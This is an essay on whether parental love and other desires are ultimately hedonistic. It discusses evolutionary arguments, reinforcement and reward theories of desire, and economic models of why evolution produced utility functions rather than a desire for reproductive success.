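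Research on pain suggests that feelings may not fully determine how a parent ranks their options. *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* describes a model in which pain hurts less when something else matters more to the person, and hurts more when the pain matters more. Experiments on animals and people have found that rewards can reduce pain. If the model is right, a parent's brain may rank the rescue above the cold, and the water may hurt less as a result. The ranking would then come partly before the feeling that was supposed to produce it. A hedonist could reply that the ranking reflects some other feeling, such as dread.

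### The cost of working out what will feel best

Schulz had already examined Stich's objections in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*. By 2013 he described the debate about reliability as an impasse, because an egoist with a sticky belief could help just as reliably as an altruist. So he looked for a difference in how much each has to do to reach the same decision.

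Schulz's argument starts from the question of why any animal has beliefs and desires. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, a post about his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition*, compares such animals with ones that have only reflexes. An animal that relies on reflexes may need to link the sight, the smell and the sound of a predator to hiding separately. If it can form the thought that a predator is near, it needs only one link, from that thought to hiding. With desires it needs even fewer links, because it can work out what to do from its goal instead of having a response ready for every situation. But working it out takes time and attention, so beliefs and desires are worth having mainly when the right response depends on many things, changes fairly often and isn't too hard to work out.

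Schulz then applies the same reasoning to egoistic and altruistic desires. In a companion post, *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, he treats egoism as a general rule to do whatever serves one's own interests, and altruism as a specialised rule for helping certain others. Egoists have to work out each time whether helping serves their own interests, while altruists only have to work out how to help. Schulz (2016) concludes in *Altruism, egoism, or neither* that people who aren't pure egoists can often decide how to help faster, and with less concentration and attention.

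Schulz replies to the sticky belief that a general desire for pleasure is useful because it lets the parent change course when circumstances change. A sticky belief removes this advantage where helping is concerned, because the desire for pleasure then always produces the desire to help. The parent still goes through the extra step but gets nothing from it. A variant that went straight from the child's danger to the desire to help would do the same things more efficiently. Schulz therefore thinks that sticky egoism would be only a temporary stage on the way to altruism or to helping by reflex.

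The argument is promising because it works even if the two parents behave identically, which is where Sober and Wilson's argument fails. But it depends on differences in time and energy that nobody has measured. A built-in step in the brain might take almost no time or energy, and if the difference is small enough, selection won't remove the step. A review of Schulz's *Efficient Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes him for not saying clearly enough what cognitive efficiency is or how to measure it. For example, one could subtract effort from performance or divide performance by effort, and the two methods could rank the same pair of animals differently. The review is mainly about his comparison between reflexes and beliefs, but comparing altruists with egoists raises the same problem.

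The altruist may also save less effort than it seems. A pluralist who runs to the lake still has to weigh the child's life against the pain of the cold water, but doesn't have to predict how they will feel afterwards if they help or if they don't.

Schulz admits that a saving in effort doesn't have to lead to altruism. It could also produce reflex helpers, or animals that have learned to help those who help them in return. Piccinini and Schulz think an innate desire to help is the best solution when the need is easy to recognise and helping is usually worthwhile, but the ways of helping are too varied for a reflex. Parental care fits this description well. Helping one's own child is nearly always good for one's fitness, but no reflex could make a parent fetch a ladder in one emergency and phone a doctor in another. Egoism makes more sense in a trade with someone who is bound to return the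 favour. With strangers, it is often impossible to work out whether helping will be worthwhile.

This conclusion is compatible with much of what Cabanac says. A general scale of pleasure and pain helps with choices that come up in many combinations, such as whether to put up with the cold for the sake of a game. A separate desire for the child's safety saves a parent from repeatedly working out whether the child is worth the trouble. An animal could have both, which would make it a pluralist.

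Showing that feelings influence every decision wouldn't be enough to establish hedonism. If hedonists rely on Stich's fixed state, they need evidence that parents have it. That evidence would be hard to get because parents couldn't report the state and it would make them behave like altruists. Altruists would have to show either that the extra step reduces fitness enough for selection to remove it, or that parents' concern for their children doesn't depend on concern for their own comfort. The second claim could in principle be tested on people who no longer mind pain or distress. If they still ran for the ladder, the hedonist's explanation would be hard to defend. But depression and brain injury, which can make people indifferent to their own comfort, often dull many other desires too, so a parent in that state who failed to help wouldn't show that concern for children depends on concern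 for one's own comfort.

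## Do we want what our desires evolved for, or what trained them?

The father with the colicky baby in Stich's example was hard to classify because what he wanted differed from what kept him wanting it. He wanted to help his baby, but he would have stopped wanting to if he had stopped minding pain. To describe a desire like his, we need to ask three separate questions. In the table, we apply them to a parent's love and to a taste for sugar.

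| Question | A parent's love | A taste for sugar |
|---|---|---|
| What is the desire about? | The child's being safe and well, or, if hedonists are right, the parent's own feelings | Sweet food, or the pleasure of its taste |
| What keeps it in place during a person's life? | Perhaps the pleasure of the child's company and relief when a danger passes | The pleasure of eating it, and signals from the gut |
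| Why did the capacity for it evolve? | Children were more likely to survive if their parents looked after them | Sweet foods such as ripe fruit supplied energy |

What a person wants can differ from both what trained the desire and what it evolved for. Carruthers notes that the gut sends the brain reward signals in response to sugar and fat, and that these signals can be unconscious. They may be part of the reason a woman keeps wanting pastries. But she has probably never heard of them, so she isn't eating the pastry to get them. She also needn't have any view about how her ancestors found enough energy to live on.

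Hedonists and their opponents disagree about what we desire. Knowing what our desires evolved for, or what trained them, does not by itself settle that question.

### "Parents really want to spread their genes"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we may want water only because wanting it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but what we want is still water. Similarly, parents who looked after their children left more descendants, but it doesn't follow that descendants are what parents really want. The philosopher Simon Blackburn calls inferring what we want from why the desire evolved the "biologist's fallacy". Richard Dawkins came close to it in *The Selfish Gene*, where he wrote that "we are born selfish", and in a later edition he asked readers to ignore such sentences.

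Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, explain why people easily make the mistake of thinking that an organism pursues the "goal" of evolution. People understand one another by asking what they want and intend, and they carry this habit over to things that have no intentions. Even physicists say that a muon, a short-lived particle, "wants to decay". The habit does more harm in the study of behaviour, because people and animals do have goals. Some mechanisms in the brain represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until that state comes about. Natural selection is easily confused with this process because it also involves feedback, in that a design's effects influence how common the design becomes.

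On Tooby and Cosmides's account, selection built our psychological mechanisms in the past, and those mechanisms produce our behaviour now. Organisms carry out their adaptations rather than pursue fitness. If their behaviour still helps them reproduce, it is because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism. The taste for sugar that led our ancestors to fruit now leads us to buy fizzy drinks, without any calculation about fitness.

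We can learn something about what is inside a mechanism from its function, since whatever motivated ancestral parents must have led them to get enough children out of danger. But more than one motive could have done this, so Sober and Wilson had to argue about which motives would do it more reliably, and couldn't rely on the function of parental care alone.

### Two meanings of "ultimate"

In a 1961 paper, Ernst Mayr gave biologists their usual way of avoiding this mistake. *Cause and effect in biology revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) summarises his distinction between proximate causes, immediate factors such as an animal's physiology, and ultimate causes, such as natural selection. Explanations of the two kinds answer different questions, so they don't compete. We can say that a mother ran to the lake both because she wanted her daughter out of the water and because parents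 who rescued their children in the past had more grandchildren.

Philosophers of desire use "ultimate" differently from Mayr. If a mother wants her daughter's safety for its own sake, her desire is ultimate in their sense but a *proximate* cause in his. The ultimate explanation of parental love is that it spread the parents' genes, but it doesn't follow that parents ultimately want to spread their genes. That inference can seem sound to anyone who overlooks the difference between the two senses. Laland (2013), in a talk also called *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, argued that biologists should keep the distinction between cause and function but could do without Mayr's terms, which he considered ambiguous and dated.

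In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, asked four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops over the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. A parent's love for a particular child has a history within the parent's own life, which the question about development covers. This history is easy to overlook if we use only Mayr's two headings.

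Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, agree with Mayr that "how" and "why" are different questions, but say that the way he put the distinction led many biologists to believe that development is irrelevant to evolution. They would replace his distinction with "reciprocal causation", in which causes run in cycles. In dairy farming, for example, keeping cattle favoured adults who could digest milk, and the spread of such adults made keeping cattle more worthwhile. Dickins and Barton (2012), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that standard theory already explained such cases, and that the critics use Mayr's distinction to make their own argument.

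*The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses Ron Amundson's related argument that nobody can understand evolution without understanding development. The article objects that if his only reason is that development is one of the causes involved, we could equally demand that evolutionary theory include all of biochemistry.

This dispute makes little difference to what parents want, because both sides are arguing about what causes love, and love needn't be *about* its causes. This is true whether or not Mayr's distinction is sharp, and however those causes operate across generations.

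### "We really want the dopamine"

Another view is that people want whatever trained their desires. On this view, a man who enjoys his daughter's company really wants the dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, or the pleasure he thinks it produces, rather than time with her.

The claim about dopamine is doubtful even as neuroscience. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about that pleasure. Even if it did both, it wouldn't follow that dopamine is what the man wants. William James, the American psychologist, gave the example of a ship that must burn coal to cross the ocean. Burning coal is still not the purpose of the voyage.

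Garson (2016) turned this point into a theory in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*. He noticed that Bentham could have meant either inferential or reinforcement hedonism when he called pain and pleasure our "sovereign masters".

Inferential hedonism, the theory that Butler, Sober and Wilson attacked, concerns what ultimate desires are about. According to reinforcement hedonism, ultimate desires persist because they are associated with pleasure, whatever the person believes. This is compatible with wanting another person's welfare for its own sake. Garson compares a person's ultimate desires to a population under natural selection, in which the desires that bring pleasure survive and the others die out. He admits the comparison is loose, since desires don't reproduce.

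An obvious difficulty is that people go on wanting things they never get. Garson's example is a monk who has wanted sex all his life and never had it. Garson replies that a desire can also be associated with pleasure because the person enjoys *imagining* its satisfaction. The monk keeps wanting sex because he enjoys the thought of it.

The same reply lets Garson explain people who expect no pleasure from what they want. A woman may long for revenge and enjoy picturing it, while knowing that she probably wouldn't enjoy taking it. Her desire is a problem for inferential hedonists, because they have to find some pleasure that she believes revenge will bring. A reinforcement hedonist can explain it using only the pleasure she takes in picturing revenge.

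The monk and the woman also show how hard reinforcement hedonism is to test. Nearly everyone who wants something enjoys the thought of having it. If Butler was right that people enjoy things because they want them, they may enjoy imagining them for the same reason. The monk might enjoy thinking about sex only because he already wants it. His desire would then cause the pleasure, and might last just as long without it.

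Garson still considers this hedonism because, on his theory, a man's concern for his daughter would disappear if it lost every connection with his own pleasure. Pleasure would govern his desires without being the thing he desires. Garson regards it as a strength of the theory that Butler and Bentham could both be right in this way. But the theory would be of little use to someone who became a hedonist to expose parental love as selfish, since it leaves the love as sincere as it seemed.

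### What would refute reinforcement hedonism?

Garson says it would count against his theory if some event in the brain caused pleasure and, separately, strengthened desires. Pleasure would then usually accompany the strengthening of desires without causing it. Some researchers believe dopamine signals act this way, but Garson doesn't think the evidence is decisive.

An experimenter could in principle block the pleasure and leave the rest of the process running. If animals or people still acquired and kept desires as before, reinforcement hedonism would be false. This is at least a realistic possibility, since Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) report in *Dissecting components of reward* that liking a reward, wanting it and learning about it are separable processes in the brain.

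The objection Garson considers strongest is that pleasure and pain may not be the only things that strengthen and weaken our desires. If helping the homeless always made a woman miserable, she might stop wanting to help. But she might still want to help if it simply left her unmoved. Garson has no argument that other mechanisms are impossible, and leaves the question to experiment. Until it is answered, the safer claim is that pleasure is *one* of the things that maintain our desires.

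Sober and Wilson's argument may also apply to reinforcement hedonism. A father whose love depends on pleasure could lose it during weeks of colic, whether or not he has any beliefs about pleasure. Garson answers that their argument compared parents who differed only in what they wanted, which made it plausible that neither kind would use more energy. But reinforcement hedonism and its rivals differ over the mechanism that maintains desires, and nobody knows how much energy the alternatives would use. This is a fair answer about energy, but the father could still stop loving his child. A parent whose love lasted without any pleasure would be more dependable, so if such a mechanism was available and used little energy, selection should have favoured it.

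### Dickinson's rats

Garson's main evidence comes from the hedonic interface theory, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's account of what pleasure is for. According to Dickinson, two systems control an animal's behaviour. One consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and responds directly to the body's needs. The other represents goals and ways of reaching them. It is flexible, but nothing in it guarantees that its goals will be good for the animal. Pleasure and pain connect the two systems by changing how much the animal values each goal.

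In one of Dickinson's experiments, a rat drank sugar water and was made ill some hours later. Its body now associated the sugar water with nausea, but its goals hadn't changed, so it went after the sugar water as eagerly as before. When it tasted the sugar water again, it felt sick at once, and it soon stopped pursuing it. The rat had to experience its own reaction before its goal would change. Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine call this *incentive learning*. They concluded that hunger works the same way. A rat has to eat a particular food while hungry, and find out how good it is, before hunger makes it value that food more highly as a goal.

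It isn't clear how generally this holds. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts it with an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, in which rats that urgently needed salt seemed to want it before they had tasted it in that state.

If Dickinson is right, pleasure and pain can adjust an animal's goals without being goals themselves. The rat goes after sugar water, and its nausea changes how much it wants sugar water. This fits reinforcement hedonism well, but it also fits inferential hedonism, as the philosopher Chandra Sripada pointed out to Garson. Perhaps the rat only ever wanted pleasure, expected sugar water to provide it, and learned otherwise from the second taste.

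Garson agrees the experiment doesn't decide between them. He argues that it supports some form of hedonism, and that we have other reasons to reject the inferential form, chiefly Sober and Wilson's argument. He thinks even Stich's hedonist would be slightly less reliable than an altruist, because a mutation might prevent the fixed state from developing. So Garson's case depends on an argument about reliability that nobody has been able to test. Dickinson's rats are better evidence for a more modest conclusion, that knowing how pleasure changes a desire isn't enough to know what the desire is about.

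### Could the reward itself be what we want?

Some philosophers have argued that we ultimately want whatever trained our desires, and they had better reasons than confusing a desire's cause with its object. Michael Slote made such an argument in 1964, when behaviourism was still influential in psychology. According to the theories he drew on, people are born with a few "selfish" drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and acquire all their other motives because those motives help satisfy the basic drives. Suppose a nurse came to care about her patients because caring brought her praise and a living. On these theories, if caring no longer led, even indirectly, to anything that satisfied her basic drives, she would eventually stop caring. Slote concluded that her concern had always depended on those drives and was therefore instrumental.

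Slote claimed only that there was "at least some reason" to think the theory might be true, and he seems to have rejected egoism later. Psychologists have since largely abandoned behaviourism. There is also some evidence that children as young as fourteen months help others spontaneously, which makes it less likely that people learn all their concern for others from rewards.

Even if the nurse's concern disappeared, that wouldn't show it had been instrumental. On Sober and Wilson's definition, she wants her patients' recovery as a means only if she wants it because she *believes* it will get her something else. Slote's test shows what her concern depends on, which might be past rewards she has never thought about. Garson could accept everything Slote's theories predict and still say that, until her concern faded, the nurse wanted her patients to get well for their own sake.

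The theories wouldn't support hedonism either. Hunger is a drive to eat, and Butler and Hume both used it as an example of a desire for something other than pleasure.

In 1990 Carolyn Morillo argued that all motivation comes from "internal reward events" in the brain, and that we ultimately want these events because we find them intrinsically satisfying. Her evidence came mainly from research on rats, which suggested that the same part of the brain drives action and produces pleasure. She called the idea "highly speculative" and the evidence "empirical straws in the wind".

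Morillo's view is more plausible than the claims about genes or gut signals, because people know what pleasure is and often want it. If the event that moves us also feels good, we might be acting for the sake of the feeling. But the same event could move us and feel good even if we were acting for something else. A mother's reward system might become active when she thinks of her daughter safe on the shore, and that activity might simply be the form her desire for her daughter's safety takes in her brain.

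This is close to the view of Timothy Schroeder, who rejected Morillo's account of the evidence. He argued in 2004 that the brain's reward centre can activate its pleasure centre indirectly, and that this explains the data better than treating the two as one. He and Nomy Arpaly later proposed that to want something is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. On this theory, if news of the daughter's safety produces the signal that the mother's brain learns from, she wants her daughter to be safe. The signal is part of that wanting, so she doesn't also need to want the signal.

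A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he confuses two senses of "reward". In everyday life, a reward is something a person has earned or knowingly worked for. In learning theory, it is whatever strengthens behaviour. Schroeder argues that learning theory explains what a reward is, that a reward is something a person wants, and that learning theory can therefore explain what wanting is. The argument fails if "reward" changes meaning partway through. His theory could still be true, but the case for it would have to rest on how well it explains the way people act and feel.

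Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, identifies a desire with the reward system's prediction that a thing will be rewarding, rather than with how the system treats the thing when it arrives, as Arpaly and Schroeder do. The difference matters in cases like Dickinson's. After its illness but before its second taste of sugar water, the rat still expects the sugar water to be good and still goes after it. But its reward system will not treat the sugar water as a reward when it comes, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory the rat seems already to have lost its desire. Pober's theory gives the more natural answer that the rat wants the sugar water until it tastes it again.

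Pleasure could also be part of a desire without being what the desire is for. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies proposes that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when one imagines it. Garson says that the monk's pleasant thoughts keep his desire going, while on Smithies's theory the disposition to have them *is* the desire. On both accounts, the monk wants sex, not the pleasure of thinking about it.

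### What does the reward function correspond to in a person?

In reinforcement learning, the reward function determines how much reward the agent gets. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn, which raises the question of what serves as the reward in humans.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, explains the learning process with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese. The mouse's brain keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect in each situation. Write *V*(*s*) for the estimate when it hears the sound, *V*(*s*′) for the estimate once it has the cheese, and *r* for the reward from the cheese. The error in the mouse's expectation is

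*δ* = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

and the mouse adds *δ* to its old estimate for the sound. If the cheese gives a reward of 1 and the mouse expected nothing from either situation, *δ* is 1, and the sound now has a value of 1. The next time, *δ* is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the mouse has nothing more to learn. If the cheese then fails to appear, *δ* is −1 and the value of the sound drops back to 0. (Most models change the estimate by only a fraction of *δ* each time.)

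Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, say that reward corresponds to pleasure and *happiness* to the error, *δ*. The second piece of cheese is therefore as pleasant as the first but doesn't make the mouse happy, because the mouse expected it. They also imagine Mary, who gets a free drink on a budget flight just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink gives her some pleasure, but her prospects are much worse than she had thought, so she is unhappy overall.

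If reward is pleasure, and the agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible, the model is psychological hedonism in mathematical form. But this comes from how Daswani and Leike set up the model, so it isn't evidence that psychological hedonism is true of people. They compared their account of happiness with data from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones and reported how happy they were. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports. A model in which happiness was just the total reward so far did about as well, at 0.59, and Daswani and Leike called the result inconclusive.

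De Font-Reaulx thinks we expect reward to be a simple signal that the brain can produce from birth, so that learning can start. He thinks we also expect it to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. He argues that each of the two main theories fails to meet one of these expectations.

*Nativism* is the view that reward consists of innate signals that respond to things like food, sex and injury. Such signals could start the learning, but they make a poor ultimate aim. If they were our ultimate aim, love and science would be worth pursuing only for the signals they led to, and the best possible life would be pressing a button that produced the signal directly, which researchers call *wireheading*. De Font-Reaulx points out that we regard such behaviour, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can resist it when we think about it.

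The *goal-based view* identifies reward with achieving the things we want for their own sake, such as our children's flourishing. These make better aims, but people have to acquire many of them. If they do so by learning, they must already have had some aim for the learning to serve, and the view needs an account of where that earlier aim came from.

De Font-Reaulx himself thinks that what trains our desires is different from what we want. Reward signals are *evidence* of how valuable something is, and the mind tries to get the value. He compares this to eyesight. Light on the retina gives us evidence of how far away a tree is, but we see the tree's distance, not the light. Someone who knows that a pleasure is artificial can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion. We can also revise our estimate of a thing's value by reasoning. For example, a man who wants a doughnut may want it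 less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

De Font-Reaulx's account explains how people can enjoy something and still suspect that it isn't worth having. But it is vague about what the value is. He doesn't want to claim that the world contains a special property of value, so he defines basic value by the part it plays in regulating motivation. He says that we could explain a man who pursued holiness even if nothing were holy. This leaves it unclear what makes a reward signal misleading. He gives the example of a signal that responds to sugar when the real target is healthy eating, and says that the agent would never learn the right values. But he doesn't explain what makes health the target for a person who loves sugar.

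In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"*, a short account of his book, Carruthers (2024) also compares pleasure to perception, but he specifies what pleasure represents. The pleasure of eating a ripe strawberry represents the strawberry as good, and he takes this goodness to be a contribution to inclusive fitness. Pleasure can therefore be mistaken, as it presumably is when someone enjoys a sugary drink that harms them.

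Carruthers says that pleasure doesn't represent fitness *as such*, so his view doesn't imply that parents really want to spread their genes. To the parent, the rescue simply seems a good thing to do. He agrees with Cabanac that we make all our decisions by comparing expected pleasure and displeasure. But he holds that the pleasure we expect from saving a life consists in the rescue seeming valuable in itself. If so, we can compare all our options on a common scale of pleasure and still be altruistic.

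### The pleasure without the outcome

We can often find out what a desire is about by asking whether the person would make a little extra effort to get the outcome if they knew they would feel the same pleasure without it. Someone who wants only the pleasure has no reason to make the effort.

Someone who wants sugar may want the taste or the energy. Many people will happily take a sweetener that tastes exactly like sugar, because they wanted the taste. A cyclist halfway through a race may refuse it because she needs the energy. The woman who longs for revenge would probably feel cheated if a hypnotist gave her the satisfaction but left her enemy unharmed. Most parents at the lake would be horrified if we offered them the relief without the rescue.

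The offer could include immediate relief from the horror the parents feel at the thought of leaving the child. A parent who understood this and wanted only to feel better would accept, because the offer would bring relief faster than a ladder would. A hedonist therefore couldn't explain refusing this offer as a way to escape the horror.

The test works only if the person believes the offer, so it can't identify Stich's hedonist, whose fixed state no offer could change. A person who takes the pleasure may also have wanted the outcome, but less. And the test concerns only what a desire is about, so we also need Slote's test to learn what keeps the desire in place.

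| If this is true of a parent | Would they take the relief without the rescue? | Would their love fade if it stopped bringing any pleasure or relief? |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential hedonism, with ordinary beliefs | Yes | Yes, once they realised |
| Reinforcement hedonism, with an ultimate desire for the child's safety | No, if that desire is strong enough | Yes, even if they never realised |
| An ultimate desire for the child's safety that needs no pleasure | No, if that desire is strong enough | No |

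A parent who refused the relief would be evidence against inferential hedonism and Morillo's view that we ultimately want reward events, but not against Garson's theory. Testing Garson's theory would require following parents who no longer got any pleasure from their children, even in imagination, to see whether they gradually stopped caring. Even if they did, they would have wanted their children to be safe for the children's own sake until then.

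## Why did evolution not make us want reproductive success itself?

Sober and Wilson's argument seems to imply something false. They argued that a parent who wants the child safe is more reliable than one who wants relief, because the child's safety is closer to what matters for fitness. But having descendants is closer still. If selection favours direct solutions, it should have produced people who want as many descendants as possible and want everything else, including their children's safety, only as a means to that.

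People clearly don't want reproductive success itself. Couples who use contraception enjoy sex while avoiding the children it would otherwise lead to, and they don't usually feel that this defeats its purpose. A man who wanted descendants above all else would donate to every sperm bank that would take him. Many people do want children, but usually only a few, and they want to raise them. Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that people readily give up expected offspring to get more of other things. Their main evidence is the demographic transition, in which fertility fell even though incomes rose.

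The same puzzle arises with food. The taste for sugar evolved because sweet foods supplied energy, but people drink diet cola for the taste, and many choose it because it supplies almost no energy.

### What a desire for descendants would require

According to Sober and Wilson's conditions, a direct solution can spread only if some ancestors had it, and it is sure to be more reliable than an indirect one only if it registers its target at least as accurately as the indirect one registers the substitute.

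For most of our history, our ancestors may not have been able to want descendants. An animal can want its young to be safe without any idea of grandchildren. By the time our ancestors could think about their descendants, they had probably long desired food, sex and the safety of their young.

The condition about accuracy is even harder to meet. Suppose a woman who chooses foods by judging their effects on her descendants is right 60% of the time. Her tongue detects sweetness correctly 95% of the time, and sweetness correctly indicates what is good for her descendants 90% of the time. By the same calculation as for the bacterium's depth detector, her taste leads to the right choice in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases. These numbers are invented, but they show how a woman could leave more descendants by wanting sweet food than by wanting descendants.

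It would be hard for selection to improve a person's judgement. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, compare a taste for carrots with inborn knowledge of why they are healthy. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, those whose taste serves them best will have more children, however complicated the reasons. Evolving a brain that was born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on health would take far more trial and error. They note that a basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even our current knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands, and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

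### Too few births to learn from

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) explains why people would struggle to learn what leads to descendants if they weren't born knowing it. People have few children, so someone who learned only from the number of their children would have very little evidence.

Their example has two options. Option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities the other way round. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. The probability of choosing A is then

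(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3.

So a third of these individuals commit to the worse option. An individual born preferring A always chooses correctly and has 5/3 offspring on average, compared with 14/9 for the learner, an advantage of about 7% in every generation. To choose correctly 95% of the time, the learner would have to try each option twelve times, and would have about 36 children before choosing.

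However, selection can't build in a preference for every good option, because conditions change too quickly. No gene could specify which valley has the most fruit this year. Economists compare this to a firm's owner and a manager who knows more about its daily business. The owner can't specify every decision, but can set rewards that lead the manager to use that knowledge to make good ones. Selection has no plans, but it can produce a similar result. People inherit desires that reflect what helped their ancestors, and use what they see around them to satisfy those desires.

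*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) worked this out for a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which an individual chooses repeatedly between options with unknown odds. An example is choosing between two foraging grounds that yield different amounts of food on different days. Robson's individuals have a utility for each outcome based on the expected number of offspring, so they don't wait to see the offspring. Robson showed that they can adapt quickly to any odds by following a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. He also showed that any rule that does best whatever the odds are must make the individual behave *as if* it had this utility function.

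In the model, the value of food for reproduction is stable enough for selection to act on, but the odds of finding it are not. This assumption is plausible for calories, but less so for anything whose effect on reproduction changes within a few generations.

### Wanting the means when causes are hard to judge

Robson's individuals learn the odds from experience. Samuelson and Swinkels ask what selection would favour in agents who keep misjudging them.

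In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an opportunity, such as a meal. It reproduces with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, and it has only imperfect signals of both. It must use one rule to turn every signal into a probability, because no brain could have a separate, well-tuned rule for every situation. Reproducing has a utility of 1, and eating has a utility of *y* for its own sake. If *δ* is the agent's estimate of *p* − *q*, it eats whenever

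*y* + *δ* > 0.

An agent that wants only to reproduce has a *y* of 0. This is best if the agent is right about the close cases, meaning that eating and not eating really are equally good, on average, when they seem so. Otherwise the agent reproduces more often if it also likes or dislikes eating for its own sake. The best value of *y* satisfies

*E*[*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*] = 0,

so that the agent is indifferent exactly when it makes no difference, on average, whether it eats.

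In one of their examples, an agent that skips a meal has a one-in-three chance of reproducing, but its estimate of that chance is random, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its chance if it eats is also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, but the agent knows this one exactly. An agent that wants only to reproduce succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that also likes eating, with *y* at its best value of 1/3, succeeds 52.5% of the time, though its estimate of its chance without the meal is no better. An agent that knew both chances exactly would succeed 55.6% of the time.

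A slightly stronger taste for food changes an agent's decision only when the choice is close, so its benefit depends on the errors the agent makes in those cases. An agent could overrate eating on average and still benefit from a stronger taste for food if it underrates eating when the choice is close.

Samuelson and Swinkels use the model to explain temptation. Suppose people can judge fairly well whether a hunting trip is too dangerous, but are bad at judging whether they can safely skip a meal, because famines may be generations apart. They will do better if meat attracts them more strongly when it is in front of them than when they would have to hunt for it. This could be why people find it harder to resist cashews on the table than cashews in the pantry.

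The model predicts a separate desire for something only when an animal doesn't understand how it leads to what the animal already wants. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate desire for courtship. The frozen lake is therefore a poor example of the theory, because a parent who wanted only descendants could easily see that a drowned child won't have any. A desire for the child's welfare would help more with ordinary care. Nobody can work out how many grandchildren will result from nursing a feverish baby for one more night, and a parent who tried might conclude that it wasn't worth the effort.

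Rayo and Robson studied a similar problem in which the agent makes good use of its own information but lacks what its ancestors' experience could have taught it. Suppose that ancestral experience favours eating *s* units of fatty food, while a person's own observations favour *t*. The best amount is a weighted average, *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*t*, where *λ* is larger the more precise the ancestral information is. The person doesn't know *s*, but will choose this amount if their utility from eating *x* units is

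*U* = offspring − [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)] × (*x* − *s*)².

If *s* is 10, *t* is 20 and *λ* is 0.8, someone who wanted only offspring would eat 20 units. With this utility function the person eats 12, which is the best amount given both kinds of information. Rayo and Robson prove that, under their assumptions, wanting offspring alone is almost never the best design. Wanting offspring alone would be best if people were born knowing everything their ancestors' experience could teach.

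They illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall because hikers meet so many of them. There is rarely a good reason to approach a large animal with sharp teeth, so a strong inborn fear does little harm. There are often good reasons to cross a river, so people do better to judge the danger from what they can see.

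The formula contains offspring, but this doesn't mean people must want them. The number of offspring depends on what a person does and on the state of the world, so Rayo and Robson could write the same utility function in those terms and leave offspring out.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

These models explain why we would want food as well as descendants, or instead of them, but not why the pleasure of getting food fades. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005, final version 2007), Rayo and Becker treat happiness as a tool for comparing options. They assume the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness and that people can't rank two options if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

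Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and a forager can't detect a difference smaller than 0.01. She is choosing between two routes that yield 50 and 55 pieces of fruit on average, and never more than 100. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 pieces, the routes would differ by 0.005, and she couldn't tell which was better. If it reached 1 at 100 pieces, they would differ by 0.05, and she could. But in a richer valley where every route yielded more than 100 pieces, the second scale would give them all a 1, and she couldn't tell them apart. So the scale has to change with her opportunities.

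Rayo and Becker prove that the best scale under their assumptions is a single step. The person is as happy as possible if the result exceeds a threshold, and as unhappy as possible otherwise. The best threshold changes with conditions. In the case they study most closely, it equals the result the person should expect given everything they know, including their own past results and how well their neighbours are doing. So people get used to success and compare themselves with others. Real happiness has more than two levels, and Rayo and Becker suggest treating the step as the extreme form of a smooth curve that is steepest near what the person expects.

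Rayo and Becker assume that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest, so their model can't be evidence for psychological hedonism. They also assume that happiness depends on things like food, health and the well-being of kin. Their model explains why happiness would adapt if it guided our choices, but it doesn't show whether we want those things for their own sake.

The other models don't assume that we seek pleasure. Robson and Robalino distinguish three meanings of "utility": a way of describing choices, activity in the brain that causes choices, and pleasure. They defend the second meaning and mention the third more tentatively. The results of Robson, of Samuelson and Swinkels, and of Rayo and Robson require only the first. In these models, a utility for eating could be a desire to eat or a desire for the pleasure of eating.

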